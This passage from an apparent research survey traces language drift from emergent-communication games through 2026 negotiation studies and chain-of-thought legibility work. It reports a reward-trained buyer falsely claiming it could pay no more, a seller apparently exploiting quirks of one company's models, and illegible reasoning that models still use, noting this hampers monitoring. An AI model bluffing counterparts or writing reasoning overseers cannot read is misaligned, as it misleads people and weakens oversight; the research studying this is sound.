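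The choice of $\pi_0$ matters. In their first paper, Lu and colleagues tried a KL penalty in the translation game, with a general model of English captions as $\pi_0$. It made both scores worse than using no penalty. They attribute this to the part of the KL divergence that rewards randomness in the model's output. Dropping that part helped, and leaves something close to Lee and colleagues' language-model reward. The reference model in the picture game has the further advantage of taking the target as input, so it favours sentences that describe the target.

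The best reranker scores a sentence $s$ by multiplying its own estimate of the probability that $s$ will lead a listener to the target, $p(\text{target}\mid s,\text{both pictures})$, by the captioner's probability for $s$, $p(s\mid\text{target picture})$. A simpler reranker learns a single score for how well a sentence suits the pair of pictures.

The results below are for similar pairs of pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time. Each speaker trained with a joint listener, which learned alongside it.

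| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people | Log-probability as English | Log-probability given the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no reward | 0.77 | 0.78 | -8.6 | -7.7 |
| Reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 | n/a | n/a |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | -442.0 | -279.6 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | -11.8 | -10.8 |
| Multi-task, low weight on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 | -18.1 | -19.7 |
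| Multi-task, equal weight | 0.90 | 0.69 | -10.7 | -10.6 |
| Simpler reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | -10.2 | -8.8 |
| Best reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 | -10.0 | -8.6 |

The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. People also did worse with every method that used the reward to update the captioner's parameters than with the captioner that had no reward training. Only the best reranker beat that captioner by a statistically significant margin.

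The reranker beats fine-tuning partly because it sees both pictures, while the fine-tuned speaker, like the captioner, sees only the target. That part of its lead has nothing to do with drift. But the difference in input can't explain why the fine-tuned speaker fell below the captioner.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues used these results to distinguish three kinds of drift. *Structural drift* is a loss of grammar and fluency, which they measured by the log-probability of a message under a general language model. The model fine-tuned without the penalty produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word, which explains the score of -442.

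*Semantic drift* is a loss of literal meaning, so that a message no longer describes its picture correctly. It is measured by the log-probability of the message under a language model that also takes the target picture as input, and by how many words and three-word sequences the message shares with the human captions. The simpler reranker sent "the tent is in the tree" for a picture of a tent on the ground. Its captioner was fixed, but the reranker had learned to select a sentence with the wrong word.

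*Pragmatic drift* is a gap between what a message means to the agents and what a person takes it to mean. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the speaker's success rate with people from its success rate with the agent's own listener. The gap is 0.48 for the speaker trained only on reward. Giving captions more weight in multi-task training made the sentences much more fluent, but it only reduced the gap from 0.23 to 0.21 and did not improve the success rate with people.

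To test whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself, they replaced the captioner's proposals with captions that people had written for the target. Every message was then fluent and true, and the reranker could only choose among them. When only the reranker learned, the agents succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When the speaker's vision network also learned, the agents succeeded 2 percentage points more often than people. When both agents' vision networks learned, the agents reached 96% and people fell to 88%.

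In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to share a narrower reading, such as a yellow hat, or even a cue in pixel brightness. One correct choice between two pictures could be luck, and a listener whose vision improves will win more often even without a private code. The four-point fall in human success is harder to explain by luck or better vision, but it is small.

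### When the commands stay the same and their meanings move

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), which Mike Lewis co-wrote four years after *Deal or No Deal*, gives stronger evidence that fixed sentences can change meaning. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas trained two programs to play a strategy game together. An instructor picks one of 500 commands that people wrote, and an executor carries it out. After both had learned from wins and losses, the executor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so the misreading gave the programs an advantage.

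Jacob and colleagues worked out how this happens in a miniature game with two shapes, two messages and two buttons. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message whose English meaning is right, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor follows that meaning. The gradients of the expected reward $J$ are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_I}\propto\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_E}\propto\theta_I-\tfrac12$$

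Each program moves towards the English meaning only while the other follows it more than half the time. If their probabilities of following it initially add up to less than 1, the pair ends up with the meanings swapped. For example, an executor that starts by following the English meaning 70% of the time will still drift if its instructor starts at 20%.

To counter drift, Jacob and colleagues make one executor serve several instructors, each playing under different rules, so that a misreading that helps one may hurt another. In the miniature game, this eliminates the drift, provided the executor starts above one half and the instructors start out alike. In the strategy game, it only reduced the drift. For each type of unit named in a command, they measured the share of build orders that went to some other type. The sum of these shares across all types fell from 2.98 to 1.98.

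### A fixed listener and a fixed set of sentences

If private meanings come from two agents adapting to each other, a listener that never changes, like the fixed partner of 2017, should reduce them. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions chosen to share few words with the captions of the other picture, then froze it and retrained their speakers. The speakers' success with human listeners rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for fine-tuning with the KL penalty, from 0.81 to 0.86 for the simpler reranker, and from 0.86 to 0.87 for the best one, but fell from 0.71 to 0.68 for the low-weight multi-task speaker.

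A speaker trained with a fixed listener can still learn to produce nonsense if its vocabulary is unrestricted. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, trained speakers with a frozen listener in a game with three pictures of coloured shapes, without captions to imitate. A speaker with a vocabulary of 15 words succeeded 90% of the time with that listener and 80% with a new one. A speaker with about 51,000 word pieces to choose from succeeded 94% of the time with the training listener but 36% with a new one, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of this speaker's output came from the vocabulary of the captions.

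The frozen listener made high-confidence predictions even for strings unlike its training data, and the speaker learned to send strings that happened to produce the right choice. Wang and colleagues replaced the listener with the average of up to 30 separately trained listeners, whose predictions tend to differ on nonsense strings. With all 30, about 48% of the speaker's output came from the caption vocabulary, and most of the gap between old and new listeners closed.

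Reranking blocks this route because the speaker can send only what the captioner proposes. But the reward never influences the proposals, and Lazaridou and colleagues warn that the method will do poorly with a more general language model whose sentences may not suit the situation. If suitable sentences make up 5% of a model's output, 20 samples will include at least one about 64% of the time, but if they make up 0.1%, that falls to about 2%, however good the reranker is.

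## Negotiation and drift in large language models, 2022 to 2026

Five years after *Deal or No Deal*, Mike Lewis helped build Cicero, a program from Facebook's parent company Meta that played the board game Diplomacy at human level. The game's seven players negotiate shared plans in conversation. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes Cicero as a language model joined to a planning module that proposed joint actions. The planned moves guided the messages, much as dialogue acts had in the bargaining programs of 2018, but a language model wrote the text, whereas the earlier programs used a retrieval system.

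### Back to books, hats and balls

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to *Deal or No Deal* with a large model and no planner. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games, each of which produced a record of the dialogue from each player's side. The researchers kept the records with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle up to ten times.

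Under the original rules, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 when copies of the model played each other, where the best possible average is 7.5. When the model played people, it rose from 0.8 to 4.9. In a cooperative version, where each player receives the sum of both scores, the average rose from 0.7 to 12.1 between copies and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people.

Most of this improvement came from learning to reach a valid agreement. Under the original rules, untrained copies did so in 6.8% of games, often failing because they invented items or lost track of what the items were worth to them. Trained copies agreed in 96.4%. The average score divided by the agreement rate is roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training, so the deals themselves hardly improved. Liao and colleagues likewise found no sign that self-play had taught the model negotiating tactics. Training on only 300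 of the human dialogues from 2017 brought the score in games with people to 4.8, about as high as ten rounds of self-play did.

Both players learned in this experiment, the condition that Lewis and colleagues blamed for the drift in 2017. People still made deals with the trained model in 76.5% of games under the original rules, so its English must have stayed mostly intelligible. The method probably helped, since the model imitated only dialogues it had written itself, and it began far more fluent than the 2017 agents. But its dialogues became less varied. Under the original rules they grew shorter and used a smaller vocabulary, while in the cooperative version they grew longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded.

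In a strictly competitive version, each player's reward was its own score minus the other's. The copies got better at agreeing with each other, but they made no progress against GPT-4 and routinely failed to reach agreement with people.

### Haggling for a reward that a program can check

The negotiation studies of 2026 went back to reinforcement learning, now under the name RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward comes from an automatic check of the outcome, and a sale price is easy to check. All three studies below use versions of a method called GRPO. The model plays the same scenario several times, and each attempt $g$ receives the credit

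$$\hat A^g=\frac{R^g-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R^g$ is its reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Details of the average vary.) As in 2017, a good outcome makes everything the model wrote on the way to it more probable.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters to haggle over Amazon products. The buyer has a secret budget $B$ and the seller a secret cost $C$. A sale at price $P$ earns the buyer

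$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

A failed negotiation scored 0, and a badly formatted reply or an offer above the budget scored -1. The seller was a fixed copy of the untrained model, and the software stopped it from selling below cost.

Training raised the buyer's average reward on 128 new products from 0.01 to 0.77. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, earned 0.40 as a buyer against the same seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.41 and GPT-5.4 as buyer earned 0.18, even though the trained buyer closed fewer deals (75% versus 91%).

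In one pair of dialogues, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and then paid $56, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25, and said "I can go no higher. That's my best offer" when closing at $30, for a reward of 0.79.

Liu and colleagues attribute the later gains to persuasion, because opening offers kept falling while about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. The seller's private notes in this dialogue mention that the buyer had capped its offer, but the seller had also named $30 as its own floor in its first reply. Separating the effect of the words from that of the prices would require replaying the same offers with neutral wording, and Liu and colleagues report no such test. The buyer's closing line was also false, since it had $26 left. If a buyer sends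 such a line whatever its budget, the seller can no longer learn anything about the budget from it, even though the English is perfect.

Bergemann and colleagues trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters as both buyers and sellers. The models first imitated negotiations written by DeepSeek-R1, then practised against a fixed GPT-4.1. The reward was the share of the available gain that the model captured, plus smaller amounts for well-formed commands and consistent offers.

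For the 14-billion-parameter seller facing GPT-4.1, imitation cut the proportion of possible deals it closed from 97.3% to 49.3%, because it held out for better terms. Reinforcement learning then raised that to 99.0%, but the seller's share of the gain ended at 40.2%, barely above the original 39.4%. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which gave no credit for the share captured either when a model sensibly walked away or when it accepted a loss, so the model could earn more only by closing a deal.

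Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained language models of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms against fixed GPT buyers. A seller's reward was the contract's value to it, scaled from 0 to 1, or -0.3 if there was no deal, with small deductions for formatting errors and long dialogues. In 1,152 test negotiations with two other buyers, training raised the score by 0.001 for the smallest seller and 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the learning rate increased the smallest seller's gain to 0.037 and the 4.5-billion-parameter seller's gain from 0.023 to 0.089. Each model was trained once, so it is unknown how much of these differences is due to chance.

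| Study | Partner in training | Weight of the KL penalty | Was language quality measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Untrained copy of the buyer | 0 | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.05 (8 billion), 0.005 (14 billion) | Not among the study's three criteria |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | Partly, mostly by checks added later |

Bergemann and colleagues say that their penalty preserves language quality, but they evaluate the model only on whether it avoids losses, how much of the gain it captures and how often it closes a deal. The penalty also keeps the model close to its state after imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the standard for language quality is DeepSeek-R1's English.

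In all three studies, the binding offer goes in a field or command separate from the message, which makes scoring exact. Unlike the dialogue-act systems, this doesn't protect the wording from drift, because one network still writes both the offer and the message, as in 2017. The wording may even be less protected than it was then, because the 2017 agents had to work out the split from the chat alone, while a buyer who can read the offer in its own field can accept it however strange the message is.

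### What a KL penalty missed

When Tabacof and Joglekar trained the smallest model as a seller at ten times the usual learning rate, its average score rose by 0.050 and it closed 87.6% of its negotiations, but its messages deteriorated. In 91.6% of its turns, a fragment of the code for its offer leaked into the message. It opened 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate", compared with 16.1% before training, and it sent unfilled placeholders such as "specializing in [mention your specialty]".

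All of the seller's gain came against one of the two test buyers, a newer GPT model. Its score didn't improve against Claude Sonnet 5, which is from a different company. The seller may have learned to exploit habits that GPT models share, though it is hard to be sure with only one buyer from each company.

The KL penalty did not prevent any of this, and KL divergence was a poor warning, because a similar divergence can come with either better offers or stray brackets. This seller's divergence from its starting point was 0.313. The largest seller, trained at three times the usual rate, reached 0.437 but closed every deal without a formatting error. The two models differ in size, so their divergences aren't strictly comparable. The largest seller's style had narrowed too, and 30.3% of its turns opened with the same three words, against 14.4% for the version trained longer at the usual rate.

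### Reasoning that no partner reads

Before each message, Liu and colleagues' buyer also writes a private thought, which the software removes before the seller sees the reply. This is a chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. RLVR rewards this text only through the outcome, so it doesn't penalize garbled thoughts that the model can still use, whereas a garbled message might hurt the outcome by confusing a partner.

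The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, the model's developers reported "poor readability and language mixing", with switches between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. Whether mixing counts as drift is debatable, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

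Illegible text is a clearer case. The same paper reports that *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (Jose, 2025) found apparently nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning. Removing them considerably reduced performance, so the models were getting some use out of them. This doesn't prove that the passages had a meaning, because a model can also use the extra length for internal computation, whatever the words are, and deleting the text would remove that too.

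### Sullivan and Koller's account of the cause

Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University, who wrote *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), asked whether RLVR alone can cause such drift. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The human distribution comes first, as it does in perplexity. Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the full human distribution, but it can appear in proofs.

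Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. A model that always wrote the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, and then gave the right answer, would earn full reward. Training could gradually move a model towards this behaviour without lowering the reward, and the drift would grow without limit.

The second theorem is that supervised learning does limit how far the model can drift from human language, because the model imitates a fixed collection of texts that includes reasoning. If its fit to these texts never gets worse than it was at the start, the model can't move arbitrarily far from them, and they are themselves a fixed distance from human language. The limit may still be very large.

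Neither theorem shows that drift will happen. Sullivan and Koller suspect that whether it does depends on the task. If a model can already solve a problem some of the time, RLVR can simply make its successful behaviour more frequent, which they call sharpening. If the model has to discover a new way to solve the problem, they expect new language to appear too.

### Three small models and school arithmetic

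They tested this on small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times by supervised learning on written solutions. To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the start to nine tenths of the way through, and gave each fragment, without the question, to three other small models. They counted the reasoning as more legible when these models more often guessed the answer that the first model had gone on to give.

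| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, supervised | Legibility, RLVR minus supervised | The same, at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | -0.24 | -0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | -0.17 | -0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Each legibility figure is the area between two curves, one for each kind of training, across the ten cut-off points. RLVR made reasoning less legible than supervised training did for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. Untrained Qwen got about 61% of the problems right, counting either its first or its last answer, but it often lost credit because it went on to invent further questions. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma had much more to learn.

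This fits the hypothesis, but only one of the three models was mainly sharpening, and it was also the largest and most accurate. The comparison is between two kinds of training, and Sullivan and Koller did not measure the legibility of the untrained models, so supervised learning may have caused part of the gap by making the reasoning tidier. Guessing an answer from a fragment also depends partly on how early the writer gets to the point.

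The samples do contain oddities. When asked how many jewels someone has if she has two fewer than Aaron's 25, the RLVR-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The answer is right, but the equation is wrong as people read it. Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models relied on their written reasoning. When they replaced this reasoning with text of similar length from the reasoning for another problem, the probability of the original answer fell for every model.

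Sullivan and Koller then tested how well models could interpret the reasoning of others trained in the same way from the same starting point. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR-trained models did worse than the supervised ones, by 0.17 and 0.09 respectively. If the five runs had developed a shared code, the models should have interpreted one another's reasoning easily. The researchers conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, which would make it hard to train one model to monitor another's reasoning.

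### Does limiting drift have to limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem has the most serious consequences. They prove that loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum reward, and infer that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on how they define drift.

Suppose people express a thought in one of two English sentences, each half the time, and a model uses them 99.9% and 0.1% of the time. Its drift is

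$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001}\approx 2.76$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the rarer sentence falls to one in a million, the drift is 6.2, and it grows without limit as the sentence disappears. Yet everything the model writes is plain English. By comparison, a model that writes exactly as people do half the time and gibberish the other half has a drift of at most 0.69. The definition counts lost variety as drift, and can count it more heavily than nonsense.

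The drift measure covers answers as well as reasoning, and the proof depends only on the answers. To earn the highest possible reward, a model must always give the answer most likely to be marked correct. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift. For example, if 90% of people solve a problem, a model that wrote only what those people write, including their reasoning, would earn full reward in ordinary human language but still have infinite drift.

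The result changes if the model comes first in the KL divergence, as it does in the usual KL penalty. The same model's divergence is then $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11, and a limit just above that would not reduce reward on this problem. If only one person in a thousand solves the problem, the divergence is 6.9. With this order, a strict limit reduces reward mainly on problems that people rarely get right.

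Those are the problems Sullivan and Koller care about most. They argue that if people's reasoning on a problem leads to wrong answers, a model that writes the same reasoning and then answers correctly must be using the words in a different sense. This is a good argument against copying human reasoning on such problems. But a model could also write a new argument in clear English. People could still read it, even though it would be improbable as human text because nobody had thought of it.

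The theorem also does not specify how much performance is lost by limiting drift. Sullivan and Koller expect the loss to vary by task and accept that some tasks may need very little drift. They plan to test the theorem experimentally but have not yet done so. The closest evidence they cite is the drop in performance when DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers penalised language mixing.
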